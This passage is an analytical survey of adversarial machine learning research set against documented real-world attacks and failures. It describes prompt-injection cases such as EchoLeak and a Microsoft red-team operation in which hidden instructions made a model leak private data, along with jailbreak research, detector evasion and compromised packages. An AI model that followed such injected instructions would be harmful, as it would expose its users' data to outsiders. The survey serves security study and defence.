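f is the model, so this is the proportion of inputs that it gets wrong after the attacker has changed them. Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 test pictures correctly, and the attacker can spoil 40 of those 95 without exceeding the limit. The error under attack is 45%, and five of those 45 errors needed no attacker.

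The true error can be higher than the error researchers report, because finding the worst possible change is usually too hard and the search they use instead may miss it. By 2018, other researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than claimed.

The limit also poorly matches what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but usually a large one by any of these measures, because nearly every pixel takes a new value. Two pictures can also be equally far from an original by the same measure, even though one looks almost identical to it and the other looks badly damaged.

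Researchers also usually assume that the defender builds one model, which must withstand every attack devised afterwards. This sequence is unusual in practice. The operators of a spam filter, for example, can look at this week's spam and retrain.

### The stop sign

Researchers have often justified studying small alterations to a model's input with the example of a self-driving car. An attacker slightly alters a stop sign, the car's model fails to recognise it and the car drives through the junction. In 2017 Evtimov, Eykholt and others showed that physical alterations could make a model misread a real stop sign, but their alterations were easy to see.

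To make such a sticker, the attacker needs some expertise in machine learning and a model to optimise against. The sticker may still fail against the system in the actual car, from another angle or in different light. The same attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and defeats any detector in any light. Signs already get knocked over, as Gilmer and colleagues point out.

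A self-driving car has to handle missing and misleading signs even if nobody is attacking it. Wind blows signs down, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. No detector finds every sign. The designers therefore need a control system that stays safe when sign detection fails, and such a system would also limit the harm an attacker could do by putting a sticker on a sign. A detector that resisted tiny alterations but missed a larger share of unaltered signs could make the car less safe.

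Human drivers notice a fallen sign and a road crew replaces it, while a sticker might stay up for months and affect only automated cars. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety sometimes strengthens an attack. However, a sticker that passes for graffiti would be subtle enough, and it could change the sign by far more than the standard game allows.

Other popular examples have similar weaknesses. Some researchers have imagined a cheque that a bank's model reads as a larger amount, but the bank will reverse the payment sooner if the picture of the cheque doesn't match the amount paid. Others have proposed a number plate that cameras misread. A driver could instead buy a spray meant to overexpose the photograph, which would also defeat a human reviewer. In each case Gilmer and colleagues ask whether someone with that goal would attack the model rather than use a method that involves no machine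 learning. The email firm's team made the same comparison in its attack tree.

### Attacking without changing anything

In the standard game the attacker can also leave the input alone and hope the model gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, because its success rate is the model's error rate on ordinary test data. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it.

Suppose a model errs on 4% of ordinary inputs. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 17 attempts for an even chance of at least one error (1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50). If a defence against small changes raises the ordinary error rate to 8%, the attacker needs only nine (1 − 0.92⁹ ≈ 0.53), about half as many. These figures are invented, but many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed did raise the ordinary error rate.

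Twitter users gave a harmless example of a real attack by posting photographs that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects whether a picture shows a hot dog. These included pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The people who took them presumably knew nothing about the app's model.

The test set attack works best when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If the recruiter's tool sometimes approves a weak CV by mistake, an applicant can benefit by applying for enough jobs. A social network, by contrast, might ban an account after its first forbidden upload, which would leave the attacker with one try per account. A low error rate doesn't fully protect a system either. On one artificial dataset, Gilmer and others showed that a powerful attacker could reliably find errors even when the model got fewer than one ordinary input in 100 million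 wrong.

### Is the small problem still worth studying?

Goodfellow disagreed with part of a paper he co-wrote, and the paper includes his dissent under his name. His co-authors reasoned that a model that errs on a larger share of possible inputs should be easier to attack. He replied that this share is mostly irrelevant to security, which depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether they happen every time and whether different models share them.

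Goodfellow's example is the fast gradient sign method, a short calculation that produces one altered version of each input. These versions are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, but most undefended models get them wrong, and an attacker can produce them directly. A defence that removes such predictable errors might therefore be worthwhile even if it adds some errors on ordinary inputs. He would decide by estimating how often the deployed system will face an attacker.

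The view that fits a system depends on who attacks it. An attacker who can make many attempts with little effort benefits from every ordinary error, while one who can run calculations on the model, or on a similar model that shares its errors, benefits from the predictable ones.

Small changes are also worth studying for a reason largely unrelated to security. A picture with a tiny change still shows the same thing, so a researcher can check the model's answer without asking a person to label the new picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant small changes as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems.

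Gilmer and colleagues tested this hope on the best defence then available for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken that defence within its stated limit. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background pixels, leaving each digit legible, the defended model failed completely. They then drew a line across each picture at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model, and typically found an error within six tries. The defence's designers had never claimed that it would withstand either attack, but its success at the toy problem had not carried over even to another simple attack on the same digits.

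They preferred work such as a spam filter by Sculley and others, who noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling suspicious words and built a filter to resist this. The filter still had a worst case, but it dealt with an attack spammers were using at the time.

Goodfellow defends small-change research on the grounds that it can reveal how deep networks work and fail, which may help security later. Rando, Zhang and colleagues made a similar case in 2025 in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They accept two reasons for studying attacks, exposing real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, and want researchers to state in each paper which one applies. They argue that if researchers can't solve small, well-defined problems, there is little hope of solving larger, vaguer ones.

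An attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails against small changes can't be fully secure. That is a good reason for some researchers to keep studying small changes, but it doesn't follow that a firm should pay for the resulting defences. Firms rarely need full security, and a filter that stops most of this month's spam is worth having.

### What security papers study and what practitioners fear

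Gilmer and colleagues wrote mainly about image recognition and about papers that appeared before 2018. Apruzzese and colleagues pointed out both limitations and looked at later work. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning (models built from neural networks), 63% evaluated on image data and 20% experimented on real systems. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where attackers are certain to exist. More than a quarter did not mention costs.

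Apruzzese and colleagues object to the gaps that the papers leave as a group, not to any single paper's use of images or a benchmark. They also found improvements since Gilmer and colleagues wrote. In one paper, the attacker alters live network traffic without knowing which packets will come next. In another, the researchers use their knowledge of audio to attack a commercial speech recogniser, because no existing gradient method worked on it directly.

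In a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini, then at Google, judged attacks by whether they introduced new ideas, targeted a real system and had a realistic threat model. He suggested content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers as better targets. Someone attacking a malware detector can hardly query it and does not know which features it extracts or which model it uses. A limit on how much the attacker changes the malware is irrelevant, since the malware only has to keep working.

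Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on the stop-sign attack, argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that unrealistic attackers also distort research on defences. They say that reviewers let attack papers assume that the attacker has generous access but expect defences to be almost perfect, even though a real defence is only one of several layers.

Eykholt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a published attack on a hospital. A doctor or nurse wants to open a patient's record without alerting a model that flags unusual requests in the access logs. The attacker computes a set of innocent-looking requests to hide the one that matters, which requires full access to the detection model. Even the partial-knowledge version of the attack assumes the attacker knows 30% of the logs, or about 24,700 requests a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor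 would see about 140.

Their estimate is rough, since it counts one request per patient and leaves out what the doctor sees colleagues do, but even ten times as many requests would be far too few. A member of the hospital's IT staff might be able to supply the logs and the model. With that person's help, the attacker could bypass the detector altogether.

Practitioners, meanwhile, have mostly ignored the whole subject. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise five earlier studies:

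- Kumar and others (2020) surveyed 28 companies. Most did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning, and their main worry was data poisoning.
- Boenisch and others (2021) found that many developers had never thought about securing their models.
- Sun and others (2021) examined phone apps that contained models and found that 41% did nothing to protect them.
- Bieringer and others (2022) interviewed developers and concluded that most did not understand the subject well enough to secure a system in use, although a third felt insecure about it.
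- Grosse and others (2022) asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures. The general response was "Why do so?"

This is weak evidence that the threats are small, because the studies also show that many practitioners had never assessed them. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, had assessed them, and in 2022 he asked why he should give priority to adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got past detection. His judgement is better evidence than the silence of a developer who had never considered the question.

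### What access do outsiders have?

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues report a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry, conducted between April and July 2023. To avoid uninformed opinions, they asked mostly factual questions, such as whether a third party could reach the training data, submit inputs, see outputs or obtain the model. They then compared the answers with the access that six kinds of attack require.

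| Attack | What the attacker does | Access it requires | Share reporting that access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alters training data to make the model worse | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Plants a trigger in training data and uses it later | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, model known | Computes an adversarial example from the model | Model and inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, model unknown | Finds an adversarial example without seeing inside the model | Inputs | 34.6% |
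| Model stealing | Copies the model by querying it | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Works out a general property of the training data | Model | 4.8% |

For each of the six, an outsider would have had the necessary access at some of these firms, but the survey does not show that anyone used it. The most common arrangement, which 32.8% reported, let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs but gave them no other access. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all. At 7.4%, outsiders could submit inputs but not see the results, like an applicant sending a CV to the recruiter's tool.

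Researchers' most generous assumptions are about how much training data an attacker can alter. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in an existing review, the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of it. Few respondents gave outsiders direct access to any of their training data. Many used public data, which an attacker could alter at its source, but it tended to make up either very little of their data or a great deal of it. Even where half of a firm's data comes from the web, a single attacker would normally control only a small part of that half.

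The attacks researchers study also often need more queries than deployed systems allow. Of 11 attacks that find adversarial examples without seeing the model, eight need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range, while more than a third allowed no queries, about 15% allowed fewer than 100 and about 15% had no limit. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers should concentrate on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

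The research is more relevant than that comparison can make it look. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the query limit is higher or absent, which was the case for about 24% of respondents. These operators can usually fix the problem easily by setting a limit. Grosse and colleagues make the same point about relevance when they discuss model stealing.

Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers, mostly in Europe and North America, through social media, LinkedIn and online communities. Respondents could report only the access they knew about, so the real exposure may be greater. The researchers also excluded anyone who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about companies like the email firm, which rents its model and lets any stranger send it text.

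### Are attackers in language-model research more realistic?

Research has moved towards language models and has largely dropped the artificial rule that attackers may make only small changes to an input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, the longer version of their workshop paper, that the new problems are harder to define. Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer wanted it to refuse. Since any text might do that, researchers let the attacker submit anything. In some studies the attacker can also fine-tune the model (train it further) or remove parts of it. It is also less clear what counts as a successful attack. For example, a model that repeats a harmful sentence on request has produced harmful text, but nobody has learned anything from it.

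Rando and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view, that the problems have become messier because researchers now study real systems instead of toy ones. That view is largely right about the choice of inputs, because a person using a chatbot can type anything. Whether the attacker can fine-tune the model depends on the deployment. Anyone can fine-tune a model they have downloaded, but a stranger who emails the firm's assistant can't.

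Recent papers on jailbreaks often state what their attacker can do. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), the attacker can query the model and read its answers but can't see its internals, training data or standing instructions. The review *SoK* (2026) covers attackers with the same limited access and attackers who can read the whole model, but it excludes fine-tuning. These descriptions are clearer than the conflicting uses of "white-box" and "black-box" that Apruzzese and colleagues found in earlier work.

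A clearly described threat model can still be unrealistic or poorly justified. The attacker in *TASO* (2025) can read everything inside models that are free to download. For commercial models, the attacker sees the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. OpenAI's interface, for example, could return these for up to 20 tokens. The paper notes that its assumptions match those of earlier work, which helps readers compare results but is not evidence about real attackers. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) goes further and describes its text-only setting as "the dominant real-world risk surface in deployed LLM systems". This is a claim about frequency, which only records of actual incidents could establish.

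Some of these attackers can do less than an ordinary user. Both *The Art of the Jailbreak* and *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* consider only a single request to the target, whereas a person who gets a refusal can continue the conversation. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks by hand than automated methods do, and that multi-turn conversations are among the techniques that succeed. A defence that has passed only single-request tests may therefore fail against a patient user with no technical skill.

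The test that Gilmer and colleagues applied to the stop sign is also useful for jailbreaks. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a study of 212 malicious services on underground markets. Some sellers used jailbreak prompts on commercial models, while others used uncensored models, which don't refuse requests. Making a commercial model harder to jailbreak won't stop sellers who already use uncensored models, and it may push others to switch to them.

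The larger difficulty for the email assistant is that most of this research is about a different attacker. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model, whereas in the hostile-email attack a stranger supplies the text and the user is the victim. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, notes that researchers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. The distinction matters because a model that reliably refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still forward a contract, since forwarding files is normal office work. A good score on a jailbreak test is therefore weak evidence that the assistant won't leak a file.

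A paper that describes the right attacker may still have tested a different model from the one a firm uses. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that either studied the security of language models or used them for security work, and found at least one of nine common flaws in method in every paper. In more than a fifth of the papers, the researchers drew conclusions about models they had not tested, for example by applying a result from a small open model to a large commercial one. In more than a fifth, they did not say exactly which version they had used. Suppliers update models without changing the name, so the email firm would have to repeat a published attack on its own assistant to learn whether it works there.

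## What do attackers do to deployed systems?

Records of real attacks on machine learning are scarce. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion", the research term for getting a model to misclassify an input, returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Journalists rarely use either term, so the search may have missed attacks described in ordinary words. The researchers therefore also asked a security company whether it came across adversarial examples in its daily work.

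### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The company sells a phishing detector that works from screenshots of web pages. Several image classifiers each do one job, such as identifying the logo, comparing the page with genuine ones or looking for a form to fill in. Together they produce a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. The detector uses the score to block or allow pages automatically, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

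Apruzzese and colleagues studied a phishing detector's results for the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often in July 2022. That month the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers inspected screenshots of the uncertain pages until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. They had to inspect about 4,600 pages, so about one uncertain page in 46 looked like a deliberate attempt to mislead the detector. The others were unlike anything in its training data, for instance because a company had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing its background.

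The researchers then worked out what the phishers had done on each of the 100 pages:

| Method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed how the company's name looks | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Stacked or tiled several forms or images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
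| Disguised the words "Log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the image | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 100 because some phishers combined methods. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking make it harder for software to read text in a picture, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. Some pages also had misspellings, such as "Passwrd", which a hurried victim may not notice.

Apruzzese and colleagues can't rule out that some of these phishers used gradients, because a blur that someone chose by guesswork may look the same as one that a program calculated. But they think it reasonable to assume that an attacker with an easy method that works would not use a harder one.

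Apruzzese and colleagues examined only pages the detector was uncertain about, which further limits the study. Their sample excluded attacks that worked so well that the detector confidently allowed the page, as well as clumsy ones that it confidently blocked. The study therefore shows that crude methods can confuse a commercial detector, but not what share of all attacks are crude. Confusing the detector was also only a partial success, since an analyst could still recognise the page as phishing. The researchers have published the 100 screenshots, so others can check their judgements.

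### What two contests show about effort

Attackers seldom leave a record of how long their work took, but contest organisers keep logs. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the logs of a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. Contestants received the code of ten phishing pages. They had to alter each page so that all seven detectors reported a probability of phishing below 0.1, without changing how the page looked in a browser. They could submit any page and see its scores, but could not look inside the detectors.

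Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The organisers ranked them by how many queries they had sent:

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack in queries, and the winning entry used the fewest. But it took much more human time than the third-placed entry. Two researchers from the security company Kaspersky finished the winning entry on day 42, while a single person had produced the third-placed one by day 12. That is 84 person-days compared with 12, or seven times as much (Apruzzese and colleagues say eight). The fourth team probably automated its queries and may have spent little human effort.

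These times are upper limits, because the researchers inferred them from submission dates and the winners, who described their approach as "wait-and-see", may have done little in the first month. The winners said they had first thought of copying the detectors by sending many queries, but gave up the idea when they saw that the leading team had needed only a few hundred. A criminal who isn't competing to use the fewest queries would have no such reason to choose slow, skilled work. An attack that needs few queries may take an expert weeks, which the email firm's attack tree recorded as a specialist's pay.

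A 2020 contest in evading malware detectors had separate rounds for defence and attack. To qualify, a detector had to catch at least 90% of the malware in a hidden test set while wrongly flagging at most 1% of harmless files. The attackers then had to disguise 50 malicious programs without disabling them. Quiring and others won the defence round with a detector that combined known signatures, machine learning and a layer meant to catch attackers testing it with repeated queries. It stopped 77% of the files attackers submitted.

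Ceschin and others won the attack round by embedding each of the 50 malicious programs inside another program, which got all 50 past every detector, including Quiring's. They knew about more complex methods but set out to show that familiar ones were enough.

The contests show that people who know web pages or Windows programs well can defeat detectors without calculating gradients. They don't show what criminals usually do, because contestants are volunteers with no fear of arrest and no need to make money.

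### Facebook's four layers

The phishing detectors in the 2021 contest returned a probability for every page anyone sent them. Facebook gives its attackers much less to work with. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at its parent company Meta, describe what happens when a spammer tries to post a pornographic image with a link. The post has to get through four layers:

1. **Automation.** Is a program doing this? This layer catches bots and scripts, including those of anyone who sends a rapid series of test posts to learn what gets through.
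2. **Access.** Did the account obtain its permission to post legitimately? This layer looks for fake accounts, hijacked accounts and stolen access tokens, which are credentials that let software act for a user.
3. **Activity.** Does the account behave like an ordinary user's? This layer looks at how quickly the account acts, what it does and whom it connects with.
4. **Application.** Does the content itself break the rules? This layer contains the detectors for nudity and hate speech that research papers usually attack.

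An attacker who can fool the nudity detector still has to get past the first three layers. Those layers mostly apply well-known security practices, and parts of them may use no machine learning.

The spammer also gets little useful feedback. After the four layers, another component decides whether to remove the post, ban the account, demand a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs) or wait. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The layers also share information. For example, if the access layer flags an account as slightly suspicious, the activity layer may allow it fewer actions.

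The activity layer works because hardly anyone who sees a spam post buys anything, so a spammer has to post a great deal, and that makes the account stand out. A spammer who posts rarely and carefully imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this gap because such spam seldom makes money. The gap would matter more on a system where a single success was valuable, such as the email firm's assistant, because an attacker who persuades it to forward one contract doesn't need to send thousands of messages.

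They describe how Facebook arranges its defences but don't report how much spam each layer stops, so their account doesn't show how well the defences work.

### Microsoft's tests of its own products

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that "basic" techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepted images and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image.

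Some attacks took more planning. In one operation, the team first used prompts in languages with little training data to find out which internal Python functions a system had. They then hid instructions in material the model would read, which made it write a script that called those functions. Running the script gave them users' private data. The attack was sophisticated, but the team wrote every prompt by hand and used no optimisation.

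The clearest case of an ordinary software flaw involved a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for converting video and audio. The team scanned the services that the application relied on and uploaded a malicious m3u8 file, a playlist that gives the locations of a video's parts. The server then sent requests to internal addresses that the team could not have reached from outside, and its response included details of what was there. An attacker could have used this technique, called server-side request forgery, to gain further privileges in the system, regardless of how well the AI model was trained.

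Microsoft fixed the known flaw by updating FFmpeg. It also changed the design by moving FFmpeg into an isolated environment with no network access, so that a similar flaw in a later version would do less harm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an attack by Weiss and others on the encrypted answers of GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Encryption did not hide the lengths of the tokens, and an eavesdropper could use them to reconstruct much of the text. The attack was ingenious, but it exploited how the services sent their data, and a better model would not have prevented it.

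Microsoft's account of its own tests is good evidence that particular weaknesses existed, because the company had access that outsiders lack and little reason to invent flaws in its own products. It is much weaker evidence of how common each kind of weakness is. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases in detail but don't count their findings by type. They also recommend trying simple techniques first, and a team that does so will find many simple weaknesses. The attackers were Microsoft employees imitating criminals, so we can't tell from their choices which methods criminals prefer.

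### Published flaws in language-model software

The best source for counts with explicit coding rules is *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They collected 529 published vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects for building and running systems based on language models. They called a vulnerability traditional if it could occur in any kind of software, and specific to language models if it arose from something distinctive to those systems, such as model files, prompt templates or generated text.

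Two researchers classified the vulnerabilities independently, and a third settled disagreements. In a first trial, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 0.91 after they clarified the rules and stayed above 0.8 for the full set.

| Type of vulnerability | Number | Share of 529 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 431 | 81.5% |
| Specific: loading model files, prompt templates or datasets | 54 | 10.2% |
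| Specific: trusting what the model generates | 24 | 4.5% |
| Specific: managing language-model workflows | 16 | 3.0% |
| Specific: training across several computers | 4 | 0.8% |

Many of the 98 "specific" vulnerabilities are also familiar programming mistakes. In 28 of them, the software loads a saved model from a file format that can contain program code, and runs whatever code an attacker has put there. The attack works regardless of what the model has learned. Wang and colleagues attribute the 16 workflow flaws to traditional weaknesses. One of these flaws let a user in one organisation edit or delete another organisation's prompts.

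The 24 flaws in the third row are different because the attacker has to mislead the model. In one case, a library called LlamaIndex didn't check Python code written by a model before running it. An attacker could use prompt injection to get the model to write harmful code. Even here, the attacker could take control of a server because of an ordinary omission in the surrounding software.

The study probably understates attacks on models. It covers only reported flaws in open-source code, and a jailbreak or a poisoned dataset often isn't a flaw in any particular version of a program. There is also no settled way to record such weaknesses. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that ordinary software has established schemes for listing and scoring vulnerabilities, but the schemes for AI remain incomplete or inconsistent. About two-thirds of the study's reports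 came from huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software, so the mix partly reflects what those people looked for.

A count also depends on how researchers classify attacks that combine both kinds of flaw. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) points out that a conventional flaw can give an attacker the access needed to manipulate a model, and that a manipulated model can make a conventional breach worse. Researchers who classify such an attack by its first step may count it differently from those who classify it by its last step.

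Wang and colleagues then looked for systems that were still running the flawed software. They used a search engine for internet-connected devices and services, and found 353,211 services that matched 21 of the projects. Of the 63,243 that responded, 28,870 (45.6%) were running a version with at least one published flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three popular projects accounted for nearly 92% of the vulnerable services: Ollama (for running models), Open WebUI (which provides a chat page) and Dify (for building applications).

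The researchers inferred the flaws mostly from version numbers, so some of these services may have had other protection. The total may also include hobbyists' machines that hold nothing of value. But an attacker could do the same search and would then only need to look up a known flaw in the version each service was running.

### Incidents involving agents

A published flaw may never lead to an attack. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to separate flaws from attacks in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Most of the events involve agents and other generative systems, and some involve autonomous machines. They recorded how each event became public and counted harm as real only if an actual person or organisation had suffered it.

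| How the event became public | Events | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| The system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone disclosed a flaw to be fixed | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers gave a demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Disclosed flaws and demonstrations make up 59% of the catalogue but fewer than 3% of the events with real harm. Most entries are the work of security researchers, so the full catalogue doesn't show how often criminals attack agents.

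In June 2025, researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack much like the hostile email in the invented firm's threat model. A specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and mail, send private data to an outsider. The victim did not have to click anything, because Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary request.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists EchoLeak among incidents, with an official severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It also notes that Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no exploitation in the wild. Kumar and colleagues therefore code EchoLeak as a demonstration. The severity score is still useful as a rating of how much harm an attack could do, but it does not measure how many people have tried.

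The 110 attacks and attempts in the wild show that people attack agents outside the laboratory. They don't show how many attackers misled a model and how many used a stolen password or an ordinary software flaw. Kumar and colleagues label the mechanisms, but an event can have several labels (just over two on average), and automatic rules assigned some of the labels. The researchers warn against using the counts to estimate how common each mechanism is.

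They also warn against calculating failure rates, since nobody knows how many agents are in use. A malware campaign with thousands of victims counts as one event, the same as a break-in at a single company. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336 events in the main group, where a generative system itself took the action. Without those 75, the share with real harm rises from 24% to 31%. The second reviewer could see the first reviewer's classifications, so there is no independent measure of agreement. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

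Even with these limits, the catalogue is more informative than most industry figures. For example, *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, cites a survey in which 88% of organisations had a "confirmed or suspected" security incident involving an agent in the previous year. That figure doesn't show how serious the incidents were, since it would include both a company that suspected its agent had leaked a file and one that lost its customer database.

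### Stolen tokens and compromised packages

Some attackers never interact with the model. In a 2026 case in Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, someone used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. A release token is a credential that developers or their automated tools use to upload new versions of their software. Anyone who holds it can publish under the developers' name, and people who trust the package will install the new version as usual.

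The same catalogue also includes a 2025 research demonstration in which 11,908 exposed credentials still worked when researchers tried them, and the affected companies had to revoke or replace the keys. In another 2025 case, Copilot returned cached contents of private code repositories, including passwords or keys that were still in use.

*aiAuthZ* describes two cases of compromised packages. The first involved LiteLLM, which lets developers use models from many suppliers through one interface. Someone published backdoored versions on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. They had about 47,000 downloads in the roughly three hours they were available. LiteLLM is an attractive target because a system that connects to many suppliers usually has the keys to its accounts with all of them.

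There were probably fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems often download the same package many times and some copies may never have run. The download count also comes from the company Beam AI, not from LiteLLM's developers or PyPI, so it is best treated as approximate.

The second package was postmark-mcp, which connects agents to an email service. Its first 15 releases were harmless, but a later one contained code that sent users' email to an outsider. A team that carefully examined an early release before adopting it would have found nothing wrong, and its agent could have kept working normally after the update.

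For the invented email firm, a package like this would cause the same harm as the hostile email, without anyone having to mislead the model. Under its current threat model, the firm reopens the analysis when the assistant gets a new tool, but not when a tool it already uses is updated. The firm should add such updates to its list.

### Sophisticated attackers

One of the incidents in *aiAuthZ* is GTG-1002, a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which attackers used coding agents to break into other organisations. The agents carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 targets. The campaign shows that capable, well-resourced attackers are interested in AI, but it isn't an example of an attacker defeating a deployed model with an optimised input.

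Attacks that exploit how a model learned don't have to be sophisticated. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* includes a case in which asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever made it output parts of its training data, including real people's email addresses and phone numbers. A study like Wang and colleagues' might well classify this leak as specific to language models, because it depended on how they memorise text. But it was also a basic failure, since anyone could type the request. Counts of ordinary and AI-specific flaws therefore can't establish how skilled attackers are.

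Neither the phishing study nor Microsoft's report identifies a criminal who used gradients or a similar optimisation method against a deployed model. Both sources are limited, so this is only weak evidence that criminals don't use them. Apruzzese and colleagues want forensic methods that could identify such attacks, and they concede at the end of their paper that real attackers may compute gradients.

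The fourth-placed team in the 2021 contest defeated seven detectors whose workings it could not see, using nearly 10,000 queries that it probably automated. Facebook's automation layer exists partly to stop that kind of rapid testing. A company that lets anyone query its detector without limit and returns exact scores has much less reason to give automated attacks the lowest priority.

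## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

Almost half of the events with real harm in the catalogue of agent incidents involved no attacker. Accidents of this kind usually happen in one of six ways, all of which could affect the recruiter's screening tool:

- Ordinary error: the model gives a good CV a low score, although the CV is much like those in its training data.
- Unfamiliar conditions: applicants start sending a kind of CV that the training data hardly included.
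- A task the system never did well: CVs may say too little about who will be good at the job for any model to predict it.
- Excessive permissions: the tool can send rejections itself, so a wrong score goes straight to the applicant.
- Wrong configuration: someone enters a threshold of 80 instead of 60, or connects a test copy to the live email account.
- A human check that does not work: a recruiter has to approve every rejection but clicks through 200 of them before lunch.

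The first three produce wrong answers. Permissions and human checks affect how much damage a wrong answer does, and a configuration mistake can cause harm even if every answer is right.

Even a system with a low error rate makes many errors when people use it heavily. If each of the email firm's 500 employees makes ten requests on 250 working days, the assistant handles 1.25 million requests a year. At one error in 10,000, it gets 125 wrong. Those errors could waste a few minutes or lose the firm a client, depending largely on what the assistant can do without approval.

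### Products that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that discussions of AI risk too often assume that the products work. For example, auditors of hiring tools mostly check whether a tool selects protected groups at no less than 80% of the usual rate. They rarely check whether its scores predict anything, so a tool that picked applicants at random would usually pass.

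To show how products fail, they started with a list of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalists had helped to compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which technology presented as AI or data-driven had caused harm by failing. They labelled the causes and merged similar labels into ten types, in four groups. The examples below are theirs.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
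| Impossible tasks | Impossible in concept | Software that claims to infer criminality from a face |
| | Impossible in practice | Crime prediction, because complete and accurate data on where crimes occur do not exist |
| Engineering failures | Design | Voice recognition that accused huge numbers of students of cheating |
| | Implementation | A formula for disability support based on corrupt records |
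| | Missing safety features | A smoke alarm that an accidental wave could switch off |
| Failures after deployment | Lack of robustness | A search engine that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of what not to do |
| | Adversarial attack | 3D-printed masks that fool face recognition |
| | Unanticipated use | Las Vegas police running unsuitable photographs through face recognition |
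| Communication failures | False or overstated claims | "AI" accounting software whose work was mostly done by accountants |
| | Misrepresented uses | Face recognition promoted to police with a lower confidence threshold than the seller later called appropriate |

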